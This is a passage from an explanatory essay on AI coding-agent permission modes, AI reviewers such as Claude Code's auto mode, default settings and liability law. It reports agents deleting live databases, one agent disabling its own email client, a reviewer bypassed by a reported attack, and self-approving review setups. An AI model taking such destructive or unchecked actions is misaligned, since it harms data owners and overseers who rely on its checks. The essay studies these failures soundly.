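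An attack can still succeed despite a score of zero. Later in August, a security researcher reported an attack on auto mode that worked in 60–80% of a small number of runs, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

In April, university researchers tested auto mode on harder tasks, in which the user's goal was clear but the limits were deliberately ambiguous (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*). Auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous actions (95% interval: 73.8% to 87.4%), partly because the reviewer doesn't examine edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all actions. Of the actions it did examine, the reviewer missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

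Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because their tasks were much more ambiguous than ordinary work. But real users also give vague instructions. The reviewer's miss rate probably depends a lot on how clearly the user has said what the agent may do.

In October, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared auto mode with no approval at all. It used 682 tasks in which an agent could easily cause harm, and another 102 in which the user asked the agent to run a program that would secretly damage a file.

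| Outcome | No approval | Auto mode | Caper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, 682 tasks | 19.7% | 14.8% | 6.7% |
| Completed safely, 682 tasks | 57.4% | 44.0% | 48.6% |
| Harm, 102 tasks | 71.6% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| Completed safely, 102 tasks | 17.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% |

On the larger set, harm was about a quarter lower with auto mode, but the agent also finished fewer tasks safely. Wu and colleagues ran the reviewer on an OpenAI model, and the runs without approval used different software around the agent, so the test isn't a clean measure of Anthropic's product.

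Caper, the researchers' own system, combines a reviewer with a sandbox. It saves a copy of the agent's working environment, runs the command, and shows a second model which files changed and which connections the command attempted. If the second model rejects the command, Caper restores the copy. Checking the command's effects helps because the same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and source code in another.

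Caper takes a median of about 3 seconds to approve a command. Over 200 commands, that adds roughly 11 minutes to the agent's run but doesn't add to the user's work. Caper can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, such as an email or a change to a remote database, so Wu and colleagues kept the network off. They also built the smaller set of tasks themselves, so other researchers should test whether Caper does as well on other tasks.

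### Better than a click, but is it better than careful review?

Even a mediocre AI reviewer should be an improvement for someone in bypass mode. It should also help anyone who approves prompts without reading them, since auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's paid testers did.

In the earlier cost example, a reviewer costs the user less than either a quick click or a careful check. If an action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful and the user would lose $10,000 if it is, a one-second click has a total expected cost of 89 cents and a one-minute check $1.60. A reviewer that catches 83% of harmful actions and takes none of the user's time leaves an expected loss of 17 cents. The one-minute check, which catches 90%, is cheaper than the reviewer only if the loss exceeds about $214,000.

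A user could also carefully check actions the reviewer has approved. Because the reviewer has already removed most of the danger, this extra check is worth the time only when the potential loss exceeds about $98,000, compared with $16,700 without a reviewer. The $98,000 figure assumes the user is as good at spotting dangerous commands the reviewer missed as other dangerous commands, but Anthropic's testers were worse at spotting them.

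The 83% is an average, though, and some users know things that no reviewer can work out. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that a request like "fix this bug" leaves out much of what a reviewer needs, including how much risk the user will accept. A better model can't recover information that nobody gave it. A person who knows that a "test" database holds live customer records may catch a mistake that looks reasonable to the reviewer.

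*Reframing* also notes that none of the 21 products it surveyed by April relied on a model to judge the user's intent, and treats this as evidence that people are more reliable. That argument is weaker now, because all five coding products compared earlier offer an AI reviewer. The argument about missing information still holds, and it is consistent with Anthropic's finding that its reviewer often misjudges consent.

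Users can supply some of the missing information in advance. Claude Code lets them tell the reviewer which services and storage they trust, and Kiro lets them mark actions that always need their approval. A user could let the reviewer handle routine commands but require their own approval for anything that touches the customer database. This is probably better than personally checking every action or none, provided the user knows which few to check.

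Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He would rather find productive ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Withholding a secret that the agent doesn't need is safer, because the agent then can't leak it.

### Do safer tools lead to riskier runs?

A driver with better brakes may drive faster and give up some of the added safety. Researchers call this risk compensation. A user with an AI reviewer might similarly run agents for longer or give them access to more valuable systems.

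Some of this is intended, since Anthropic advertises auto mode as a way to leave agents running for hours on large tasks. If the reviewer prevents a fixed share of the harm, the user can work out how much more the agent could do before total harm returns to its old level.

| Change | Harm let through before | Harm let through after | Increase in use that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| From bypass mode to a reviewer that misses 17% | 100% | 17% | 5.9 times |
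| From approval by Anthropic's testers to auto mode, same commands | 86.4% | 11.0% | 7.8 times |
| From no approval to auto mode, Wu and colleagues' larger set | 19.7% of tasks | 14.8% of tasks | 1.3 times |
| From a careful user who catches 90% to a reviewer that misses 17% | 10% | 17% | None, already worse |

The answer depends mostly on which test better resembles real work. By Anthropic's figures, a user would have to run agents several times as much to lose the benefit, while by Wu and colleagues' figures, running them a third more would be enough. Auto mode users' 25% lead in pull requests doesn't show how many more risky actions their agents take.

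Riskier work could matter more than longer runs. If a user who trusts the reviewer moves an agent from test files to a production database, a mistake could easily do a hundred times as much damage, which would outweigh any of the gains in the table.

In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82% of respondents said they would be more likely to allow a request in a controlled or isolated environment. This is sensible if the environment contains the damage, but it becomes a problem if the environment protects users less than they think.

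*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) cites a study in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but believed it was more secure. The study shows that a tool can make people overconfident, but it isn't evidence of risk compensation because it doesn't show that the developers took on riskier work as a result.

A vendor could test for risk compensation by giving the reviewer to randomly chosen users and recording which systems their agents access over the following months. Measuring only harm per action would miss the effect, because that rate can fall while total harm rises.

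More risk isn't necessarily bad for the user. Someone who runs twice as many jobs at the old level of risk may be better off, just as the driver gets home sooner. But the people whose data the agent can reach share the risk and may gain nothing from the extra work.

### Does the checking move somewhere else?

Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that when users stop watching an agent, checking moves to the people and software that set its permissions, record its actions, test its results and repair its mistakes. They call this the reduced-supervision paradox because an agent becomes more useful as people watch it less, but also depends more on whatever replaces their attention.

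One study examined 63 public documents about agents, including 46 research papers. Forty clearly described the tools the agent acted through, and 37 clearly described how it recorded its actions. Only 6 clearly described a check before a consequential action, 4 a checker independent of the agent, and 2 a way to recover from mistakes. One clearly described how someone affected by an action could challenge it.

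The audit is better evidence of poor documentation than of missing safeguards. Shi and DiFranzo chose the documents deliberately rather than at random, one person did the coding, and many documents mentioned these safeguards without giving details. Researchers writing about how well an agent fixes bugs have little reason to explain how a customer could complain. The audit also can't show that checking moves elsewhere when a team reduces supervision, since it doesn't follow any team before and after that change.

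*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga et al., 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer rose by 51% in a year, while the typical change roughly doubled in size. The company attributes over 80% of the growth in the number of changes to AI agents. The agents saved work on writing code, but reviewers couldn't keep up with the added code, and the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

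Meta then automated part of the queue. Its system scores the risk of each change, has a model review those that qualify, and can merge them without a person. It has merged more than 331,000 changes. Changes that went through the system caused production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, but this mostly shows that Meta chose safe changes to automate. A fair test would randomly assign similar low-risk changes to human reviewers or the system.

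Other companies can now do something similar with an ordinary subscription. Since September, Copilot has been able to approve pull requests if an administrator turns the feature on, according to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026). A company that did so and also used Copilot's command reviewer could have Copilot write the code, approve many of its own commands and sign off on the result. Shi and DiFranzo warn that a checker can share the blind spots of the system it checks, and that risk would be especially high in this arrangement.

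Users can also stop checking the agent's work altogether. The developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* showed no sign of replacing the control they gave up. Meta could build a replacement because it saw its review queue growing, but a developer who works alone has no such queue and may not notice that nobody is checking.

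## How much do default settings decide?

A default setting applies to everyone who doesn't choose another one. People tend to keep it because changing it takes effort, many never notice they have a choice, and some take the default as advice from whoever set it.

The classic field evidence comes from retirement savings. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) studied a large US company that switched from asking new employees to join its savings plan to enrolling them unless they refused. Of those hired after the change, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired in the year before it. Many of the new members also kept the preset contribution rate and investment fund, a combination few earlier employees had picked.

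*When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 studies of defaults, with 73,675 participants. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.83). If half of a group would normally choose an option, an effect of that size would raise the share to roughly three-quarters when the option is the default. Results varied widely, and two studies found the reverse effect. Defaults had a stronger effect when people saw them as a recommendation or as the status quo.

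### A default that users feel every day

People usually keep a default because changing it takes effort, but keeping manual approval takes effort too. Someone enrolled in a savings plan can forget about it for years, while a user who approves actions manually has to respond to every prompt. If changing the setting takes a minute and each prompt takes 10 seconds, the user recovers that minute after avoiding six prompts. At Kiro's rate, a user with sessions of median length would reach six prompts in the second session.

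So we would expect users to move away from a manual default over time, and in Claude Code many did. In June 2026, when Manual mode was still the default, a quarter of interactive sessions began in bypass mode. Users had to choose this deliberately, because they can reach bypass mode only by enabling it at launch or saving it as their own default. A saved default persists, so someone who chose bypass mode for a hobby project in spring will still be in it in autumn, perhaps with access to a live database, unless they remember to change it.

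Most sessions didn't start in bypass mode, but some of those users had already switched from the manual default to the AI reviewer or accept-edits mode, and many had saved allow rules. Anthropic's figures don't show how many sessions kept every prompt. They also don't distinguish users who were content with the prompts from those whose employer had blocked bypass mode or who were deterred by the word "dangerously."

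### How the defaults changed in 2026

Claude Code's auto mode went from a restricted option to the default in about five months. When it launched in March, it was available only on Team plans and needed an administrator's approval, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*. In July, Anthropic renamed the "default" mode "Manual". The old name still works in settings files, so `default` there selects Manual mode.

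From August 14, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode. Anthropic left it optional for Enterprise customers and for people who use Claude through its API or a cloud provider, to give administrators time to review the change. According to Anthropic's changelog (2026), auto mode became the default for cloud providers on September 25 and for every plan and provider on September 28, for sessions in the terminal and in VS Code. Sessions still start in Manual mode for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law.

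On September 29, Anthropic extended the auto default to some scripted runs, which have no user at the keyboard, but it moved them back to Manual on October 16 without giving a reason in the changelog. When a scripted run is in Manual mode, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless the user has arranged for something else to approve it. In late October, Anthropic announced that most other Claude apps would also start in auto mode on Pro, Max and Team plans, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before their organisations' defaults changed.

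Earlier, on May 22, Cursor had stopped offering new users a mode called Ask Every Time. A week later it released Auto-review as the "recommended default". New users who want to approve every action themselves now have to choose Allowlist mode and leave the list empty, which few people would guess from the name.

The other three products still leave their AI reviewers off.

| Product | Where a new user starts | Status of the AI reviewer |
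|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Auto mode | On by default since August to September 2026, depending on the plan |
| Cursor | Auto-review | Recommended default since May 29, 2026 |
| Codex | Sandbox, with prompts at its boundary | Optional |
| GitHub Copilot | Manual approval | Optional, generally available since October 26, 2026 |
| Kiro | Prompts for many actions | Optional for paid users since November 10, 2026 |

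OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends that Codex start with read-only access in folders without version control, where mistakes are harder to undo. In the desktop app, users must enable Auto-review or Full Access in the settings before that option appears in the permissions menu, and enabling it doesn't select it.

Price may help explain the split. Cursor doesn't charge extra for its reviewer, and Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team users for its own on the day it announced the new default. Codex counts reviews toward the user's usage, and Giri and Raina write that Kiro charges them to the user's plan. Users would probably object if a company turned on a feature by default and it used up their allowance.

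OpenAI sets a different default for its own staff. The configuration in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* turns Auto-review on and forbids running Codex outside a sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues found that most Codex Desktop use inside OpenAI goes through the reviewer, but this may reflect the company's configuration as much as its employees' preferences.

### Whose setting does a new default change?

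None of the five companies appears to have published how many users kept a new default. Anthropic is well placed to find out because its Pro, Max and Team users got auto mode about six weeks before most others. It could compare how the two groups' behaviour changed during those weeks, including how many users returned to Manual mode and how often their agents did serious harm.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code takes its starting mode from a launch flag if there is one, then from a saved setting, and otherwise from the built-in default. Every session that starts in bypass mode does so through a flag or a saved setting, so changing the built-in default did not directly affect those sessions. The change affected people who had never chosen a mode, including careful users who were happy with Manual and had seen no reason to save it.

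Users who had saved another mode may be asked once whether to switch to auto mode. Accepting adds a check on the agent's actions for bypass users and removes one for Manual users. Anyone who declines keeps their setting. Users who have no saved mode and turn on bypass mode with a flag each time aren't asked.

The new default can still make bypassing permission checks less common over time, because new users no longer face the stream of prompts that led earlier users to do it. Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping the checks entirely.

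Cursor went further and tried to move users out of stricter modes they had chosen. Its approval prompts began to include a pre-ticked box labelled "Enable Auto-review". A user who clicked Run to approve one command also changed the setting for all later ones. In *Run mode not respected*, Boudreaux reported this as a bug in June and argued that the box should never be ticked by default. A Cursor employee replied that it was "an intentional nudge", but conceded that it wasn't clear enough about consent.

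Another user describes the consequences in *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*. They had always used Allowlist mode and watched commands closely, but the editor began running commands without approval, and one of them led to the deletion of a database. The user changed the setting back at least ten times before learning about the box. Cursor's staff explained that unticking it once, or dismissing the suggestion, would stop it coming back ticked. The staff defended the design by arguing that most people in Allowlist mode click Run without thinking, so Auto-review is safer for them.

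That may be true of most people, but this user was apparently reading the commands and still missed the box. The design relies on the same inattention that Cursor cites for replacing manual approval. The two forum threads show that a vendor can weaken a choice the user has already made, but not how common the problem was.

### What makes a default harder to change

An administrator can turn a default into a rule. In Claude Code, one managed setting removes auto mode and another removes bypass mode. If the administrator only sets the organisation's starting mode, employees can still switch modes during a session. Cursor gives team settings priority over personal ones. According to Rojas, Copilot administrators can forbid the mode that allows everything while keeping the AI reviewer available. They can also choose the mode in which sessions start. Since August, users of Copilot's command-line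 version have also been able to set their own starting mode (GitHub, 2026).

Employees whose administrators block bypass mode can still get most of the same freedom by saving a rule that allows any Python program. To prevent this, administrators also have to control the rules, and Claude Code has a managed setting that applies only the organisation's own permission rules. Even then, employees can approve the remaining prompts without reading them carefully.

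Saved rules weaken the auto default less easily than they weakened the manual one, because Claude Code suspends the broadest rules in auto mode. A narrow rule such as `npm test` stays in force. The reviewer also blocks attempts to start another agent without approval or a sandbox. But the suspended rules return in Manual mode, so a user who switches back to be more careful may find that Python runs without any check.

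Claude Code makes it easier to switch to auto mode than to bypass mode. In Manual mode, a prompt for a shell command can include the answer "Yes, and switch to auto mode", which offers the switch when the interruption is likely to annoy the user. Users can also press Shift+Tab to reach auto mode without a confirmation. They can't enter bypass mode from a session that began without it enabled. Claude Code also ignores a project's own settings file if the file would start a session in either mode, so downloading someone else's project can't loosen the user's controls that way.

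Putting a warning in a setting's name is probably the weakest of these measures. Codex's least restricted mode is called `--dangerously-bypass-approvals-and-sandbox`, but OpenAI also accepts `--yolo`, which is quicker to type and sounds like a joke. Bypass mode might have been even more popular in Claude Code if its flag didn't contain the word "dangerously", but nobody seems to have tested this. The word also has less effect on people who save the setting, since they no longer have to type it.

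### What vendors gain from fewer prompts

Longer runs use more computing time, which customers on usage-based pricing pay for. Users also complain about approval prompts, and a tool that stops for every command will look slow next to a rival that doesn't.

The order in which Anthropic introduced the new default is weak evidence that usage fees were not the main reason for it. Anthropic started with subscribers and took on the cost of the reviews. On a fixed-price subscription, an agent that works all night costs the vendor money, at least until the user reaches a limit and buys a bigger plan. If usage fees were the main reason, we might expect Anthropic to have started with API customers, who pay for everything they use. But business customers needed notice, which could explain the order by itself.

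Vendors also have a reason to be careful, because when an agent deletes a database, the headlines name the product. An AI reviewer may strengthen that incentive. If a user approved the destructive command, the vendor can blame the user's approval, but in auto mode the vendor's own software let the command through. The incentive is strongest for dramatic failures that someone can trace, since a password leak that nobody notices doesn't hurt the vendor's reputation.

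The companies are also more cautious in their instructions than in their defaults. Anthropic's documentation warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations. Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode* calls its recommended default "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and advises people who want strict control to approve calls themselves. These warnings are accurate, but the defaults also apply to users who never read them.

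### Does the new default make users safer?

The case for making an AI reviewer the default rests on approval fatigue, which Gomes and McPeak cite in defence of Cursor's reviewer in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. If most users approve prompts without reading them, they would be better off with an AI reviewer, and only a default would reach those who never open the settings.

Whether moving everyone to an automated reviewer reduces harm depends on how accurate the reviewer is and how many users were already careful. Suppose careful users catch 90% of dangerous commands and the rest catch 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did. If the reviewer catches 83%, the move reduces harm unless more than 91% of users were careful. If it catches only 19%, as auto mode did on Ji and colleagues' deliberately ambiguous tasks, the move increases harm if more than 7% of users were careful. People would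 probably also do worse on ambiguous tasks, which would raise the 7% threshold, but the reviewer's accuracy in ordinary work matters more than the exact number of careful users.

The case against making autonomy the default is that defaults change what people regard as normal. In the meta-analysis, defaults had stronger effects when people read them as recommendations, and someone who installs Claude Code today will reasonably conclude that agents are meant to run without asking. They may never learn which commands need checking. Besides removing permission prompts, auto mode encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, so users lose some chances to notice a misunderstanding.

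Users have little reason to revisit this default, unlike the manual one. When the reviewer wrongly allows an action, they see no prompt and face no delay, so they should stick with the default much as people did with the savings plan, whether or not it suits them. That is good for users who would otherwise have drifted into bypass mode, but worse for those whose work becomes more dangerous and who never think to change the setting.

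The new default is probably an improvement for most users who had been clicking through prompts, but it is weaker for high-stakes changes. Anthropic advises users to review these personally, which requires them to notice that a job is high-stakes and change modes before it begins. Users who stopped reading prompts are unlikely to do this reliably. A rule that forces a prompt for particular commands, such as a deployment, works better because it also applies in auto mode and an administrator can set it once for everyone.

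## Would liability make users and firms keep closer control?

Legal liability, the duty to compensate people for harm, makes a company bear more of the total loss from a bad deployment. This gives the company's administrator more reason to require an AI agent to ask for approval before a deployment.

A freelancer who works alone might use the agent from the earlier example, which could delete customer records and cause $100,000 of damage. Without liability, the freelancer would bear only $10,000 of that damage and would do best to click through without checking. The one-minute check becomes worthwhile once the freelancer's expected loss from a deletion reaches about $19,300. Liability would raise it to that level if customers had just a 10.3% chance of recovering the other $90,000.

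For this to happen, the customers have to notice the harm, trace it to the freelancer, sue and win, and the freelancer has to have the money to pay. Lawsuits are also expensive, and *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) includes administrative expenses in its analysis. Few of the students who lost a day's access to DataTalks.Club would have found it worth suing.

### Paying for carelessness or paying for harm

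Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause however careful they were, while under negligence they pay only if they took less care than the court thinks they should have. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares how well the two rules reduce accidents, setting aside legal costs and people's dislike of risk.

The table shows the freelancer's expected cost per action if a court treats the one-minute check as the standard of care and customers always recover what the law allows. It uses the earlier assumptions of a 1 in 10,000 risk and catch rates of 13.6% for the click and 90% for the check.

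| Rule | One-second click | One-minute check | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0.89 | $1.60 | Click |
| Strict liability | $8.67 | $2.50 | Careful check |
| Negligence | $8.67 | $1.60 | Careful check |

Both rules lead the freelancer to check carefully, but they differ in who pays when a careful check misses something. Under negligence, that remaining risk costs the customers an average of 90 cents per action, and the freelancer can ignore it. The freelancer will therefore run an action that brings in $2.00 of value for them, even though its total cost to everyone is $2.50. Over 10,000 such actions, the customers can expect to lose $9,000 without compensation. Strict liability would stop the freelancer from running these actions.

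Shavell distinguishes the level of care from the level of activity. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* points out that courts ask whether a driver was speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making. With coding agents, a court would probably look at how a company supervised the run that went wrong, and much less at whether it needed 60 hours of agent work that day. This is a weakness of negligence, because dropping approval prompts makes it easier to run more agents.

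Strict liability has a weakness of its own when the damage is more than the injurer can pay, which *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2024) calls the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a freelancer has $18,000 in assets and an agent that could do $1 million of damage to customers. Under strict liability, the click costs the freelancer $1.58 per action and the careful check costs $1.68, because bankruptcy limits the loss either way. Under negligence, the check is the less expensive choice, since a careful freelancer owes nothing and loses only $1.50 of time. Below about $17,100 in assets, neither rule gives the freelancer enough reason to check, even though checking would reduce total costs for everyone by about $75 per action.

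### Vendor, firm and employee

Three parties can usually reduce the risk. The vendor can improve the AI reviewer, write clearer prompts and choose safer defaults. The firm using the agent can limit its credentials, require a sandbox and keep backups elsewhere. The employee can read the command. If the law made the firm pay for the whole loss, the vendor would have less reason to fix a flaw that affects thousands of firms, while making the vendor pay for everything would give the firm less reason to keep backups.

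Negligence can handle this fairly well in theory, because each party can avoid paying by taking proper care. In practice, a court has to work out what each party should have done. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of AI agents misbehave. One agent, asked to protect a secret, disabled its own email client without properly checking that the secret was gone. The person who made the request, the owner who gave the agent so much access and the company that trained the model all contributed. Shapira and colleagues consider responsibility for such harms unresolved.

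Contracts also shift losses toward users. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or the previous 12 months of fees. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms capped it at the greater of $100 or six months of fees. Someone who paid $200 a month could therefore recover at most $2,400 from OpenAI or $1,200 from Anthropic. Business customers sign separate contracts. The dialog in which Claude Code users accept responsibility for bypass mode also shifts losses toward them.

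A cap like this weakens the vendor's incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a better reviewer would prevent 70 accidents a month that cost $10,000 each. That would save $700,000 a month in total, but a vendor that owes at most $2,400 per accident would save no more than $168,000 in compensation. It might still improve the reviewer to protect its reputation.

These terms bind only the people who accepted them in the dialog, so a customer whose records disappeared can still sue whoever was at fault. Customers can also take their business elsewhere, which gave the car rental firms that depended on PocketOS some influence over it even without a lawsuit. The drivers whose bookings vanished had almost no influence, so liability matters more for people in their position.

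### What the law covers in December 2026

| Law | Status on December 5, 2026 | Does it reach a developer who turns approval off? |
|---|---|---|
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026 | Generally no, unless they supply a defective product themselves |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn in October 2025 | No |
| EU AI Act, human oversight duties | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Rarely, because they cover only high-risk systems |
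| California's AB 316 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Yes, but it only removes an excuse |

Ordinary negligence law applies alongside all of these and is still the most likely basis for a claim against someone who let an agent run unchecked.

#### The Product Liability Directive

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, including software, even if they were not careless. The EU corrected the starting date in May 2026, but some guides, such as Product Law Perspective's (2026), still give December 9 as the cut-off. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones, which could happen quickly with coding agents because they change so often.

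The directive applies to software, but it leaves out much of the harm that AI agents can cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. PocketOS could not have claimed for its database, and the developer who lost 48,000 working files probably couldn't have either. Someone whose agent wiped their family photos might have a claim. Leaking a password doesn't destroy or corrupt data, so the victim would usually have to rely on data protection law, which the directive leaves in place.

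Where the directive does apply, it puts pressure on the vendor. A court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, and a vendor would have trouble arguing that bypass mode was unforeseeable when a quarter of interactive sessions start in it. The court must also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. A claimant could use this argument about a sandbox or an AI reviewer, though the vendor's warnings about the product's limits would count too. Contract terms can't limit what the injured person recovers, so neither the damage caps nor the bypass dialog would protect the vendor.

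The directive lets courts reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault, so a user who turned approval off and lost personal files might receive less. But a vendor can't use a developer's carelessness to reduce what it owes a stranger.

The developer does not become a manufacturer just by using an agent. Switching to bypass mode is also unlikely to count as a "substantial modification", since the vendor supplies the mode and knows people use it. But if the developer's company sells software that the agent wrote, the company is the manufacturer. If unread code makes the product defective and the defect injures a consumer, the company's review records are not in themselves a defence. The directive gives some firms a strong reason to check the code their agents write, but less reason to check the commands the agents run while writing it.

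#### The AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help victims who sue over harm from AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let courts presume that the defendant's fault caused the harm unless the defendant showed otherwise, and order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission published its withdrawal of the proposal on October 6, 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025).

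The Parliament had gone further in 2020 by calling for strict liability for the operators of high-risk AI. That would have covered firms using such systems as well as their makers, and in Shavell's terms it would have given those firms a reason to limit their use. Now that both ideas have been dropped, a European business that loses data because of another firm's agent mostly has to rely on its contract and on national law.

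#### The AI Act

The AI Act sets duties in advance instead of compensating victims. Its *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Article 26* requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

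These rules describe good oversight better than most company policies do, but they seldom apply to coding agents. The Act's main list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, so an agent that helps run an electricity grid might qualify. Ordinary software development, such as fixing a web shop, isn't on the list.

The European Union also postponed the duties in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. They now apply from December 2, 2027, for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices. The regulation did not change the wording of the two articles.

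Firms that use coding agents must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, though the new text says they need not guarantee any particular level. The Act calls these firms "deployers", a term that excludes personal, non-professional use, according to Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. The duty therefore covers freelancers but not hobbyists. A short course on permission settings might well satisfy the rule, which doesn't require anyone to keep approval on.

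#### California's AB 316

Under AB 316, a defendant in a civil case who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The full text is in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* and is only a few sentences long.

In California, a developer who ran an agent in bypass mode can no longer argue in defence that the agent deleted the records by itself and that no person had approved it. But the customer still has to establish a claim, usually by showing that the developer failed to take ordinary care, which the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) describes as a duty under existing law. The developer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it, or that the vendor or the customer was partly to blame. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow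 but targeted", which seems right.

A Canadian tribunal had rejected a similar excuse in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about a discount, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, although no employee was supervising the chatbot's answers. The case shows that a court may not need a special statute to hold a company responsible for what its chatbot tells customers.

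Companies will likely find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, describes a "responsibility gap" in criminal law, where neither an agent's developer nor its user could have predicted what it would do. That gap is narrowing for destructive commands. After the incidents involving Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, a company would struggle to convince a court that it couldn't have foreseen an agent deleting a live database. Krook would hold users strictly liable when a risk is common knowledge, and the risk of database deletion may already meet that test.

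### Why the employee seldom pays

An employer is usually liable for harm that its employees carelessly cause while doing their jobs. In many countries the victim can also sue the employee, but has little reason to, because the employer has more money. The employer could in theory recover the money from the employee, but the law often limits this. California's Labor Code, for example, requires employers to cover losses that employees incur as a direct result of doing their work.

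This arrangement makes sense because the employer can pay more than an employee and controls the training, the deadlines and the agent's access. Few employees could pay for a lost customer database, so making them liable would raise the judgment-proof problem.

Liability that falls on an employer affects the employee using the agent only through how the employer responds. If a new law raises the employer's loss from $10,000 to $100,000, an employee who already feared losing their job over an accident has no more to lose than before. The employer has to change the job, for instance by allowing more time for review or rewarding people who catch mistakes.

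Employers can't easily see whether someone read a prompt, but they can see which settings and credentials an agent has. Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 risky actions a year and, on average, about one causes harm. If that harm costs the company $10,000, a control that prevented all such harm would be worth up to $10,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, the control would be worth up to $100,000 a year, enough to pay for separate test systems or for someone to maintain a sandbox. We therefore expect liability to change what agents can access sooner than it changes how carefully employees read prompts.

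A company could also respond badly to liability by forbidding bypass mode while keeping a demanding output target. Employees would find ways around the ban, and the risk would stay about the same despite the stricter policy.

### Approvals on paper

The main objection to relying on liability is that courts might accept any click of approval as reasonable care. Negligence depends on what a court accepts as reasonable care, and a record that a person approved the command looks like care. If any click were sufficient, the freelancer would again be better off clicking than checking carefully. The only effect of liability would be that some users in bypass mode would start clicking.

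Liability could even make oversight worse. By the earlier figures, a person who clicks through approval prompts misses about five times as many harmful actions as an AI reviewer. A company that feared lawsuits might still choose the person, because it could then show that somebody had approved the action.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human can take the blame even though they had little control over what happened, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

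In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the safety operator behind the wheel had been looking at a phone. US accident investigators criticised the operator's inattention, but also Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its failure to guard against their complacency. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the company settled a civil claim with members of Herzberg's family.

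An employee who approves several hundred commands a day is in a similar position. If one of those commands deletes a database, the log will show that employee's name next to it. At Bashi AI, the log named the technical lead even when an agent had submitted the approval.

Courts don't have to accept the approval log at face value. They can ask how many prompts the employee had to answer that day, how long each answer took, whether the prompt explained what the command would do, and whether the employee could refuse without missing a deadline. An employer that expected someone to judge 650 commands a day could hardly claim to have had effective oversight. The AI Act requires that the people overseeing a system have the competence and authority to do so, and a court might treat this as the standard of reasonable care even where the Act doesn't apply.

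This reply is convincing as it applies to the employer, but it depends on good evidence and a patient judge. The dangerous command looks obvious after an accident, when the court sees a single prompt containing the word `volumeDelete`. The employee may have seen it as the ninetieth prompt of the afternoon. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute, says in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." If judges share that belief, they will ask why the employee missed the command rather than whether anyone could have been expected to catch it.

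Strict liability avoids much of this problem, because a firm that must pay for harm regardless of how careful it was gains nothing from a worthless approval. It would choose whichever control prevents the most harm for the money, which might be an AI reviewer. But careful firms would also pay for accidents they couldn't reasonably have prevented.

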